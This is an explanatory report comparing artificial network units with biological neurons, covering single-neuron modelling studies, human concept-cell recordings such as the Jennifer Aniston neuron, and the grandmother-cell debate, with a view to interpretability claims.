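# Artificial neurons and biological neurons: what interpretability claims can take from neuroscience

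## Biological neurons, artificial units and how single ones are studied

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many small calculations in successive layers. Its designers based the layout loosely on the brain, and most papers call each of these calculations a "neuron". This report calls it a unit and uses "neuron" only for the living cell. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what goes on inside trained networks, often study units one at a time, much as neuroscientists record single neurons while a person or an animal looks at pictures. Some have gone further and compared particular units with concept cells, which are neurons in the human brain that respond to one person or place, however differently that person or place is presented. The strength of such a comparison depends first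 on how alike units and neurons are, and on whether the two fields measure them in the same way.

### What a neuron does

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons of many types. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* describes the basic cycle that nearly all of them share. One neuron releases molecules called neurotransmitters at a synapse, its junction with the next cell. The next cell receives them on its dendrites, the branching arms that collect input, and its voltage rises or falls slightly. If the voltage rises far enough, the cell fires a spike, a sharp electrical pulse that travels down its axon and makes the far endings release neurotransmitter. Both the timing and the rate of spikes can carry information. For instance, a maggot neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs fires faster the further the body stretches.

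The timing of a neuron's inputs also matters. In the simplest textbook description, the integrate-and-fire model, each arriving spike adds a small bump of voltage that then leaks away, and the cell fires when the bumps add up to a threshold. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, simulated a version in which a bump starts at 5 millivolts and decays to 5e^(−t/20) millivolts after t milliseconds. An inhibitory input subtracts 5 millivolts instead. Two excitatory spikes that arrive together raise the voltage by 10 millivolts. If the second comes 20 milliseconds later, the first bump has faded to 1.8 millivolts and the sum peaks at 6.8, which may not reach the threshold.

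Dendrites do more than add up their inputs, because many synapses carry NMDA receptors, whose current depends on the local voltage. The effect of one input therefore depends on which of its neighbours on the branch have just been active. A branch can also produce its own small spike. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, review simulations of pyramidal neurons, the large branching cells that make up much of the cortex. In those simulations, a human cell could sustain about 25 independent local spikes at once, and a rat cell about 14.

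Finally, the synapses change. The psychologist Donald Hebb pointed out in 1949 that pathways in the brain grow stronger with use and weaker without it, and much of learning seems to consist of these changes. Slower-acting chemicals called neuromodulators alter how whole brain regions behave over seconds to minutes.

### The artificial unit and its name

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed function f:

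y = f(w · x + b)

Suppose a unit has inputs x = (1, 0.5, 2), weights w = (0.8, −1.2, 0.3) and bias b = −0.2. The total is 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.6. One common choice of f, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the unit outputs 0.6. If the second input rises from 0.5 to 2, the total drops to −1.2 and the output to zero. The GPT-2 language models use a smoother function, the GELU, which gives about 0.44 in the first case and −0.14 in the second. A biological neuron has no equivalent of this negative output, since it cannot fire fewer than zero spikes.

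The formula has no term for time. A unit that receives the same inputs again gives the same output, so any memory has to come from how the network connects its units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the network's errors. They normally stay fixed when the network is used afterwards.

One such unit also cannot compute some simple functions. The standard example is "exclusive or" (XOR), which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. With inputs of 0 or 1, the unit would need w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, but b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0, which contradicts the last condition. A network of these units needs a second layer to compute XOR, but a single human pyramidal neuron may be able to do it alone. Shapira and colleagues describe a dendrite that produces a calcium spike when either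 of two input pathways is active but not when both are.

Artificial units and biological cells share the name "neuron" for historical reasons. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts were trying to describe the nervous system. They treated each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and showed that a network of such devices can carry out simple calculations with true and false statements. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 kept the on-or-off output and gave each connection a weight, which the machine adjusted according to whether its predictions were right. The adjustable weights borrowed Hebb's idea that learning happens in the connections.

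Engineers' use of the word "neuron" comes from McCulloch and Pitts's hypothesis about biological cells. Neuroscientists moved past that hypothesis long ago, and the science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that the McCulloch and Pitts framework is "complete rubbish". Engineers kept the formula and the vocabulary. Backpropagation, which made it practical to train deep networks in the 1980s, did not come directly from neuroscience. The shared name reflects a common origin, but it isn't evidence that a unit in a current model behaves like a cell.

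### What counts as one unit

In a large network it is not always obvious which element deserves the name, and the convention depends on the architecture.

Convolutional networks, long the standard kind for images, slide small windows of weights across the picture. Each window, or filter, computes one number at every position, producing a map. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* notes that researchers disagree about what to call a neuron in these networks. The papers it discusses mostly use the word for the whole filter with its map, which others call a channel, while some researchers use it for a single position in the map. A layer with 256 channels and maps of 14 by 14 positions has 256 neurons by the first definition and 50,176 by the second.

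The usual practice of treating one channel as one unit affects any comparison with the brain. A channel applies the same weights everywhere in the image, so if it detects a face in the top left corner, it will also detect one in the bottom right. If the largest value in the channel's map is taken as its response, indifference to position follows almost automatically from the design. A biological neuron has no such built-in weight sharing, so if it responds to a face wherever the face appears, some mechanism in the brain must produce that indifference.

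Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, treat text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feed-forward blocks, which contain the units that researchers study, then process each token's vector separately. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) describe how one of these units works in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. The unit's input weights and bias produce a single number, its activation, as in the formula above. The activation then multiplies a second vector, the output weights, and the model adds the result to the residual stream.

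Each unit has one vector that detects a pattern in the input and another that it writes to the output. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call these the key and the value. In one of their examples, the key detects text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and the value favours "while" as the next word. Few units have a key and value that match this well. Even in the upper layers of the model they studied, the value's top word matched the word that actually followed the key's strongest trigger only about 3.5% of the time, though this is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

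Many newer models complicate the picture. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied twelve models from families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, whose units have two reading vectors in place of one. The activation is the product of two numbers:

activation = g(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Here g is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. If the first number is large and positive and the second is large and negative, the activation is strongly negative, and the unit subtracts its output vector from the stream. So the same unit can push the model towards a word in one sentence and away from it in another. Units are still counted the same way as before. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, defines a unit as one number in the middle of the block together with the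 row of output weights it multiplies.

By this convention, attention layers contain no units, so even a complete catalogue of a model's units would leave them out. Geva and colleagues estimate that these layers hold about a third of a typical transformer's parameters.

### Fitting a network to one neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London tried to measure how much a biological neuron differs from an artificial unit by finding how large an artificial network is needed to imitate one neuron. They started from a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, including its dendrites, ion channels and synapses. They fed the simulation random streams of input spikes and recorded the voltage at the cell body and every output spike. Then they trained networks of different sizes to predict that output, millisecond by millisecond, from the same input. As a check, they first ran the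 procedure on an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, and a network with a single hidden unit was enough to imitate it.

Modelling the pyramidal cell took a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. The network accounted for 94.6% of the variance in voltage. On spikes it scored an AUC of 0.991, which is the chance that it rates a random millisecond with a spike above a random one without (guessing scores 0.5). The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the requirement as five to eight layers. The seven layers have 896 channels in total, close to the "about 1,000" units in Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) and within the "600-900" in ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the authors' own research centre.

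Fitting the simulated neuron takes a deep network mainly because of its NMDA receptors. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed them from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units fitted the cell just as well.

The figure of 1,000 is very rough. Each of the 896 elements is a channel, a filter that slides along the time axis, and the whole network has around ten million trainable parameters. Beniaguev and colleagues call its size an upper bound, because training may have missed a smaller network that would work as well, and they searched only two types of network. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a smaller network whose memory consists of internal quantities that fade slowly, roughly as a cell's voltage does. It reached the same standard on the same simulated neuron with about 53,000 parameters, and a version that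 grouped neighbouring synapses into branches needed about 8,000. Many of the original network's ten million parameters seem to have made up for its lack of such a memory. This also weakens a suggestion that Timothy Lillicrap of DeepMind made to Quanta Magazine, that a 50-layer image network might correspond to ten neurons.

The standard of accuracy matters as much as the type of network. *Dendrites and Efficiency* recounts a 2003 result that a two-layer network could stand in for a pyramidal neuron, but studies of that period tested only whether a model predicted the average firing rate. Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, simulated a hippocampal cell and found that two layers explained 96% of the variance in its voltage below the firing threshold, about as much as deeper models did. All of these models missed the small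 jumps in voltage that reach the cell body when a dendritic branch fires its own spike, and these jumps have a disproportionate influence on exactly when the neuron fires. An AUC-type measure did not show the difference, because nearly every millisecond contains no spike and most of a model's score comes from those milliseconds.

That criticism bears on the newest work in this line. A 2026 study from the same Jerusalem group, announced in AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, concludes that human cortical neurons perform significantly more complex computations than those of other mammals, because they are harder for artificial networks to imitate. The data release, Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, covers twelve simulated rat cells and twelve simulated human ones, and the two groups' complexity scores do not overlap. But the complexity index is a logarithm of the shortfall from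 a perfect AUC. In the values behind the published figure, that shortfall runs from about 0.0024 to 0.0032 for the rat cells and from 0.0043 to 0.0072 for the human ones. The difference is consistent, but it is harder to say how much it means for what the cells can do.

All of these studies compare a network with a simulation. Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist, told Quanta Magazine that nobody can yet record the full input-output function of a living neuron, so real neurons may be more complex still. However, Beniaguev and colleagues note that only the first layer of their network corresponds to synapses, which learning can change, while the later layers represent the fixed physics of the cell. A neuron may therefore have the depth of a seven-layer network without being able to learn everything such a network can. *What can a neuron compute* (2026) tests what a neuron can learn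 within this limit, by optimising the strengths and locations of the synapses on a simulated rat cell. The cell learned to classify images and sounds, and it solved XOR and a ten-bit parity problem (deciding whether the number of active inputs is odd or even). These results don't show whether rats' brains train neurons to do such tasks.

I would not take any single ratio away from this literature, tempting as "one neuron equals a thousand units" is.

 

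One unit can compute far less than one cortical neuron. But interpretability researchers usually compare the responses of the two, and there the gap matters less. A unit deep in a network receives input that many other units have already processed, so its response can be as complex as a neuron's even though its own arithmetic is trivial. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) places much of the neuron's complexity inside the cell and much of the transformer's in the interactions between units.

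### Selectivity, invariance and codes

Comparisons of responses need a vocabulary, and both fields use roughly the same one. Suppose an experimenter shows six stimuli to four elements, which could be neurons or units, and notes the strength of each response (the numbers are invented):

| Element | Photo of Anna | Drawing of Anna | Written name "Anna" | Photo of Ben | Photo of a dog | Photo of a car |
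|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

Selectivity is how far an element responds to one kind of stimulus and not to others. A and B are both highly selective, and C is not selective at all. Invariance is how far the response stays the same when the same thing appears in a different form. A's response is invariant for Anna, but B's is not, and B may be responding to something about that one photograph. C is also perfectly invariant, but only because its response is the same whatever is shown, so invariance means little without selectivity. D responds to two unrelated things. Interpretability researchers call such a unit polysemantic, and the related term for neurons is mixed selectivity. Whether the two things are unrelated is the observer's judgement, since perhaps D responds to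 things one sees in a street.

Other terms describe how a group of elements represents things. In a localist code, each element stands for one thing, so 100 elements can represent 100 things. In a distributed code, a pattern over many elements represents each thing, and each element helps represent many things. A code is sparse if only a small share of its elements is active for any one stimulus. A sparse code can be distributed, though people often confuse sparse with localist. For example, if a different pair of the 100 elements represents each thing, the group can represent 4,950 things. This code is sparse because only 2% of the elements are active at a time, and distributed because each element belongs to 99 pairs. A neuron that rarely fires could therefore be part of a localist or a distributed code.

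Geva and colleagues' language model was not very sparse by this standard. A typical piece of text switched on between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 units in a layer. Annotators also found an average of 3.6 patterns per unit, which later writers cite as evidence that units are polysemantic. This evidence is weaker than it looks because one text could count towards several patterns and the patterns could be related, such as a military topic and the final word "base". There is a separate dispute about why units respond to several things and whether superposition (more features than units) explains it.

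### Ranking responses, then intervening

Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers both start by presenting many stimuli, recording how strongly one neuron or unit responds to each, and examining those that produce the strongest responses. Geva and colleagues did this for 160 units, ten from each of their model's 16 layers. They ran every prefix of every sentence in the training text through the model and kept the 25 that activated each unit most strongly. Graduate students then described any pattern shared by at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every unit, and 65% to 80% of the top prefixes matched one.

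A unit's top-ranked examples can mislead. If the average unit is active on a tenth of all text or more, 25 examples cover only a small fraction of its activity, and nobody in this experiment looked at the rest. For gated units, the top examples also leave out the strongest negative activations, which are at the bottom of the ranking.

Experiments on neurons more often use too few stimuli. Suppose a neuron responds to one picture and ignores 100 others that the experimenter chose at random. A neuron that responds to 1% of all things would ignore all 100 with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so this one could still respond to many things that nobody showed it.

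Ranking also doesn't show whether the element affects what the system does next. To find out, researchers intervene. In networks, they usually use ablation: they set a unit's activation to zero or some other value, run the same input again and see how the output changes. Removing the NMDA receptors from a simulated cell is the same kind of test. In a living brain, researchers can't repeat a run under identical conditions, and current from an electrode in a patient affects many cells around the tip.

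Researchers have far more access to artificial networks than to brains. Gurnee and colleagues describe artificial networks as fully observable and easy to modify in any way, and their own experiment depends on that access. They recorded all 98,304 units of a GPT-2 model over 100 million tokens and compared each one with every unit in four more copies of the model, which differed only in their random starting weights. Only 1,253 units passed their threshold for having a counterpart in the other copies. Nobody can run such an experiment on people. Electrodes in a patient record spikes from a few of the brain's 86 billion neurons, but they don't measure the synaptic strengths behind those spikes. Even the number of neurons recorded is uncertain, because studies report recorded units. A unit is a set of spikes that researchers attribute to one neuron (a single unit) or to several they cannot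 separate (a multi-unit).

According to *Visualizing Weights*, researchers can easily observe every activation, weight and gradient in a network, but working out what those values represent is hard.

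## Concept cells in the human brain

Concept cells are the most natural neurons to compare with artificial units. They lie in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, amygdala and entorhinal cortex and is central to forming memories. A single concept cell may fire in response to photographs of an actress, a drawing of her and her printed name.

Researchers can record these cells only because some people need brain surgery for epilepsy. Drugs fail to control the seizures of about a quarter of people with the disease, and surgeons can sometimes remove the tissue where the seizures begin. If scans don't locate it, they implant electrodes and monitor the patient for a few days to a couple of weeks. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers record neurons during that time. Wires 40 micrometres thick stick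 out a few millimetres beyond the tip of each electrode and pick up spikes from the nearest neurons. Software sorts the spikes by shape, since spikes from different neurons tend to look different at the same wire. In one 16-minute recording, a wire in the hippocampus picked up 17,439 spikes. Only 1% of them came from a neuron that responded to a picture of the Taj Mahal, and its response did not show up in the unsorted spikes. Sorting often fails to separate neighbouring cells, so many of the units recorded in these studies are multi-units, which combine spikes from several neurons.

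### The Jennifer Aniston experiment

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reported recordings from eight such patients. The researchers had earlier found a recorded unit that fired only to three quite different pictures of Bill Clinton, and they designed a search for more. In a screening session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some added after the researchers interviewed the patient. Each picture appeared six times for one second, in random order. In a testing session soon afterwards, the researchers showed three to eight different views of each person or thing whose picture had set off a response.

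A neuron counted as responding to a picture if its median number of spikes over the six presentations, counted between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared, was at least two and exceeded the average before the picture by more than five standard deviations. The neuron that became famous for responding to Jennifer Aniston averaged only 0.02 spikes in 700 milliseconds at rest. Five standard deviations above that was 0.82 spikes, so the two-spike rule was the stricter one for this cell.

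They then tested for invariance with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The patient with the Aniston neuron saw 87 pictures, seven of which showed Aniston alone. For each threshold number of spikes, the curve plots the share of the seven Aniston pictures above it (the hits) against the share of the other 80 above it (the false positives). The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random Aniston picture drew more spikes than a random other picture. For this neuron it was 1.00. The researchers repeated the calculation for 99 random groups of seven pictures and called a response invariant only if the real group had a larger area than all 99, which would happen by chance about once in a hundred tries.

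The testing sessions produced recordings of 993 units (343 single units and 650 multi-units). Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and those 132 responded to an average of 2.8% of the pictures. Fifty-one of the 132 were invariant by the ROC test, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Thirty-eight of the 51 responded to a particular person, and the rest to landmarks, animals or food. Eight of the 51 responded to two people, or to a person and an object. Six of those eight were multi-units, so the two responses may have come from two neighbouring neurons.

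The Aniston neuron, in the left hippocampus, fired about five spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after each picture of her alone. It hardly reacted to other faces and did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. A neuron in another patient's right hippocampus fired to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, the letters "Halle Berry" and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other people dressed as Catwoman. One multi-unit responded to the Sydney Opera House, to its written name and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. The patient presumably confused the buildings because they look alike, so the response to the temple does not show that the firing followed the patient's belief.

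The ROC test has the same difficulty. Seven photographs of one woman resemble each other more than seven pictures drawn at random, even when her clothes and the angle vary, as they did here. A neuron that responded to a certain face shape and hair colour could therefore pass. Written names avoid this problem, since letters look nothing like a face. Patients saw names in 18 of the 21 testing sessions, and eight of the 132 responsive units fired to pictures of a person or thing and to its name, but to no other name.

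Quian Quiroga and his co-authors did not claim that any of these cells represented only one person. They had found pictures that triggered the cells in sessions of only about half an hour, which suggested to them that each cell would also respond to things they had not tested. Whether such a cell should be called a "grandmother cell" is a separate dispute.

### Voices and smells

Researchers next tested the same person across different senses. *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009) describes an experiment that presented each person or thing in three pictures, as a written name and as a name spoken by a computer voice. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes two of the results. A neuron in the left hippocampus fired to all three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg.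 A neuron in the entorhinal cortex fired to Saddam Hussein in every form and to nothing else in the set.

With only six or so presentations per stimulus, some responses could be due to chance. *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* reports a later experiment that presented each picture and name 30 times. Of 450 units recorded in six patients, 35 responded, most of them to just one person each. One hippocampal cell's firing rate rose from about 4 spikes per second to 14 for everything connected with Jackie Chan. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* extends the findings to smell, describing a neuron in the amygdala that fired in response to a picture of a banana, the written word and the smell.

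### Shared looks or shared associations

Many of these neurons respond to more than one person, and researchers disagree about why. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston neuron also fired to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) explain such cases by association. The neuron did not fire to the rest of the cast, so they think it reflected a link in that patient's own experience rather than the category "actors in *Friends*". They also show a cell that fired to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both fought Sylvester Stallone in the *Rocky* films, but not to Stallone himself. Another fired to aeroplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the comedy *Airplane!*.

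In examples like these, it's easy to find a link between two celebrities once one knows which two a cell prefers. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala* (2025), Cao, Wang and colleagues proposed that many such neurons respond to people who look alike. Their four experiments covered 3,581 neurons from 19 patients. In the main one, 12 patients saw ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities. The researchers classed 155 of the 1,577 neurons they analyzed as "identity neurons" because their responses differed from person to person and the response to at least one person was two standard deviations above the average for all 50. Of these, 53 responded to one person and 102 to several, usually two or three.

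Cao and colleagues measured how alike the faces looked by running the photographs through an artificial network trained to recognise faces. They used the activations of its units to place the photographs on a two-dimensional map, with similar faces close together. Of the 102 neurons, 42 responded only to people within one region of the map. Patients also rated how closely they associated each pair of celebrities. The researchers sorted 62 neurons by both measures. Looks alone accounted for which people set off a response in 16 of these neurons, association alone in 6, both in 21 and neither in 19.

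Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that many of the responses could be false positives, because each photograph appeared only once and the criterion was weak. The arithmetic partly supports this objection. The first test had a 5% false-positive rate, so about 79 of the 1,577 neurons would pass it by chance. The second test would remove only some of those, since one of 50 scores will often lie two standard deviations above the mean. Chance can't explain all 155 neurons in the group, but it might explain up to half of them. However, each person appeared in ten photographs, so a neuron's preference for a person does not rest on a single trial.

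This sample may also not represent concept cells in general, because Cao and colleagues left out every neuron that averaged less than 0.15 spikes per second. In their experiment, a given celebrity appeared in one trial out of 50, so a neuron with the resting rate and response of the Aniston cell would have averaged roughly 0.1 spikes per second and been excluded.

Both sides cite timing as evidence. Arruda and Quian Quiroga note that the neurons for a single person responded after 438 milliseconds, which is late for visual processing. But the neurons that grouped people by looks responded after 264 milliseconds, well before those that grouped them by association (387 milliseconds). Even 264 milliseconds may be too slow to settle the question. Rey, Fried and Quian Quiroga (2014) report in *Timing of Single-Neuron and Local Field Potential Responses* that responses in this region typically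 start at around 300 milliseconds, much later than a direct connection from the visual cortex would predict.

Responses to strangers' faces are the hardest result for the associative account to explain. Cao and colleagues showed ten of the patients 144 photographs of strangers. Twenty-six neurons had a preferred region of the map that contained some of the new faces, and on average they fired more to those faces than to the other new faces. The patients had no memories linking these strangers, so association can hardly explain this. The difference in firing was small, though, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

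Part of the disagreement comes from what each group counts. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, whose recordings appeared in November, use a much narrower definition:

| Work | What patients saw | What a cell had to do | Number that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quian Quiroga and colleagues (2005) | Several views of each person or thing; names in most sessions | Prefer one person or thing across views (ROC test) | 51 of 132 responsive recorded units |
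| Cao and colleagues (2025) | Ten photographs of each celebrity | Respond unequally to different people, and strongly to at least one | 155 of 1,577 neurons |
| Niediek and colleagues (2026) | Pictures and their written names | Respond to exactly one picture and to its name | 86 of 339 responsive recorded units |

Cao and colleagues did not test names in their main experiment, and they describe their subject as identities rather than concepts. Some of their 155 neurons might have responded to a name, but others surely would not have. Niediek and colleagues removed 25 units that responded to more than one picture, so their concept cells are selective partly by definition.

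The evidence so far suggests that the medial temporal lobe contains both kinds of cell, as Cao and colleagues propose. They found the same mixture in a public data set of identity neurons from an earlier experiment. Visual similarity can explain why some cells respond to several people, but not why a cell responds to a printed name or to both an aeroplane and an actor. *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features*, from January 2026, extends the debate beyond faces, with data on 1,770 neurons from 15 patients who looked at objects. Its examples include cells that responded according to an object's meaning and one that responded according to how memorable the object was.

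### Learning, recognition and recall

Celebrities make a poor test case for this dispute because looks and associations go together, with a correlation of 0.40 in the patients' ratings. An experimenter can avoid the problem by creating an association between two pictures that look nothing alike. Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015) did this with 14 patients in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*. They first found neurons that fired to a person but not to a landmark, or the other way round. Then they showed the patient a composite image of that person in front of that landmark, and tested whether the patient had learned the pair.

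Ison and colleagues recorded a hippocampal neuron that fired at 13.1 spikes per second when the patient saw a picture of a family member and at 3.6, no more than at rest, when the patient saw the Eiffel Tower. After the patient learned, in a single viewing, that the relative was at the Eiffel Tower, the neuron fired at 7.6 spikes per second to the tower alone. Its response to other landmarks fell slightly, so the change was not a general rise in activity. Of the 51 recorded units that responded to a picture before learning, 21 began to fire to the picture paired with it, compared with two or three expected by chance. When the researchers aligned the trials by the moment each patient learned the pair, the rise in firing was abrupt and matched the improvement in the patients' answers. The session took about half an hour, so this experiment doesn't show how long such a change lasts.

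This is better evidence for the associative account than responses to actors from the same film, because the researchers chose the pairs in advance. It also changes what "invariance" means here, since a concept cell that responds to a person across very different pictures can start responding to a building as well after one new experience. Responses to a new acquaintance can also form within a day or two, as they did in the 2009 experiment, and Ison and colleagues mention cells that responded to researchers whom the patients had not known before.

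Other experiments hold the picture constant to test whether the firing depends on what the patient notices. Quian Quiroga, Mukamel and colleagues (2008), in *Human single-neuron responses at the threshold of conscious recognition*, showed five patients familiar pictures for 33, 66, 132 or 264 milliseconds and immediately covered each one with a masking image. After each trial, the patient reported whether they had recognised the picture. Patients reported recognition in 47% of the 33-millisecond trials and 96% of the 264-millisecond trials. Of 440 recorded units, 68 responded to at least one picture.

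A neuron in one patient responded to pictures of the World Trade Center. When the picture was shown for 66 milliseconds, the patient recognised it in three trials and did not in five. The neuron fired five to eight spikes in each trial with recognition and none in the others. Across 29 responses with four recognised and four unrecognised trials of the same duration, firing was clearly higher with recognition. The picture was identical in both cases, so the difference must have come from inside the patient.

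Quian Quiroga and colleagues call these responses "all-or-none", which describes the best examples better than the average one. When they used the spikes from a single trial to infer whether the patient had recognised the picture, the median area under the ROC curve was 0.71, where guessing gives 0.5. Attention may also explain some of the difference between recognised and unrecognised trials, since a patient who looks away for a moment won't recognise the picture, and little information about it will reach the medial temporal lobe.

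Concept cells can respond to what a patient is thinking about even when a different picture is on the screen. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, studied 61 concept cells in 12 patients who compared pictures. Thirty-three of the cells fired to a picture that did not normally activate them, but only when the task required the patient to compare it with the cell's preferred concept.

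Some neurons that respond to a video clip also fire when a person recalls it with no picture present. In another experiment from 2008, thirteen patients watched clips of 5 to 10 seconds several times, did another task for up to five minutes and then said aloud which clips came to mind. They recalled 83% of the clips. One neuron in the entorhinal cortex averaged 15.6 spikes per second during a clip from *The Simpsons* and 2.1 during the others. When the patient recalled that clip, the neuron's firing rose about a second and a half before the patient began to speak. The average firing rate of 154 responsive cells in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex also rose in the three seconds before patients spoke, but only for the clips those cells had responded to most strongly. Cells in the frontal lobe that had responded to particular clips showed no such rise.

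Those researchers did not check whether the cells responded to the same character in other forms, so some may not have been concept cells. Niediek and colleagues did check, in a study that used a short illustrated story built from up to 12 pictures that had set off responses in a morning screening. That evening, before the patients saw the story, they tested the cells again with those pictures and the matching written names. The patients then learned the story and repeated its contents in order. In the hippocampus and amygdala, concept cells fired more while the patient was recalling the cells' preferred item than while recalling other items. The researchers measured firing over the five seconds before the correct picture appeared, which could include the patient saying the name aloud. Hearing the name could have contributed to the increase, although in some cells firing rose before the patient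 spoke.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a 2024 study in which hippocampal neurons that responded to a particular person became active again when a pronoun referred to that person. The word "she" is the same whoever it refers to, so which neurons respond must depend on the patient working out who is meant.

### What the cells may do for memory

These findings fit a proposal about declarative memory, the memory for facts and events that a person can put into words. An event such as meeting a friend in a café combines things that have no fixed connection. In Arruda and Quian Quiroga's account, one group of concept cells represents the friend and another the café, and the event makes the groups overlap, so that some cells for the friend begin to respond to the café as well. The cells act as pointers to networks in the cortex that store details such as what the friend looks like, and do not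 store those details themselves. This would explain why the cells respond so late, since the cortex would already have recognised the friend by then.

The account predicts that concept cells are active when a memory forms. Mackay, Reber and colleagues (2024) found this in *Concept and location neurons in the human brain*. Patients learned where items belonged on a screen, and their concept cells fired more on trials they later remembered.

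It also suggests that the cells might become active together again during sleep, when the brain is thought to strengthen new memories. Niediek and colleagues recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients during the night after the patients learned the story. They focused on ripples, which are short bursts of fast electrical oscillation in the hippocampus. During ripples in slow-wave sleep, the spike counts of pairs of concept cells had an average correlation of 0.18, against 0.04 for pairs of unresponsive neurons with similar firing rates. The 0.18 comes from only 13 pairs. All the concept cells in the comparison also responded to something in the story, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the story from a general tendency of concept cells to fire together. A larger set of selective neurons gives some evidence for an effect of the story. The pairs that fired together most during recall also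 did so in later slow-wave sleep, but did not differ significantly from other pairs before the patients learned the story.

During slow-wave sleep, 11 of 28 pairs of cells in the hippocampus fired in the order in which their items had appeared in the story, which is no better than chance. By contrast, place cells in rats, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot, replay the order of a route. Niediek and colleagues suggest that the human brain must store the order of events in some other way.

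Researchers also have not settled whether some hippocampal neurons represent a whole event, such as meeting a particular friend in a particular café, rather than its parts. Recent studies reported neurons that were active both when a patient imagined an episode and when the patient later recalled it. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that these studies compared only one trial of imagining with one of recall, and that a neuron representing one person in the episode would give the same result. An experiment with more trials, which tested separate memories involving the same person, found no sign of neurons specific to one event.

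The firing of concept cells depends on the stimulus and also on what a person has just learned, recognises or is trying to remember, sometimes with nothing on the screen. The cells are in the medial temporal lobe, a region that memory depends on. The patient known as H.M. lost much of this region on both sides to epilepsy surgery and could no longer form new memories, though his perception remained close to normal. But the surgery removed millions of neurons of every kind, and none of the experiments described here silenced a concept cell to see whether the patient then failed to recall the person it responds to. The burst of spikes before a patient says a name may help produce the memory, or activity elsewhere in the brain may cause both.

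## The dispute over grandmother cells

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that stands for one thing, such as one's grandmother. The researchers who found the Aniston neuron did not call it a grandmother cell, although it looked like one. In a commentary published alongside the recordings in 2005, Charles Connor wrote, "No one wants to be accused of believing in grandmother cells." Most neuroscientists reject the idea, but a few psychologists reply that nobody proposed the version these critics have refuted. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, but recordings can test some of it.

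### Konorski, Lettvin and Barlow

The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed grandmother cells in 1967, calling them gnostic units. Gross (2002) traces Konorski's reasoning in *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”*. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that neurons at successive stages of the visual system respond to more and more specific patterns, and Konorski supposed that the series continues up to cells for faces, hands and places. He also knew of patients who could no longer recognise one category, such as faces, after damage to one part of the cortex. Gross's laboratory soon found neurons in monkeys that fired selectively to hands and faces. But even the most selective face cells usually fired to several other faces too, though more weakly.

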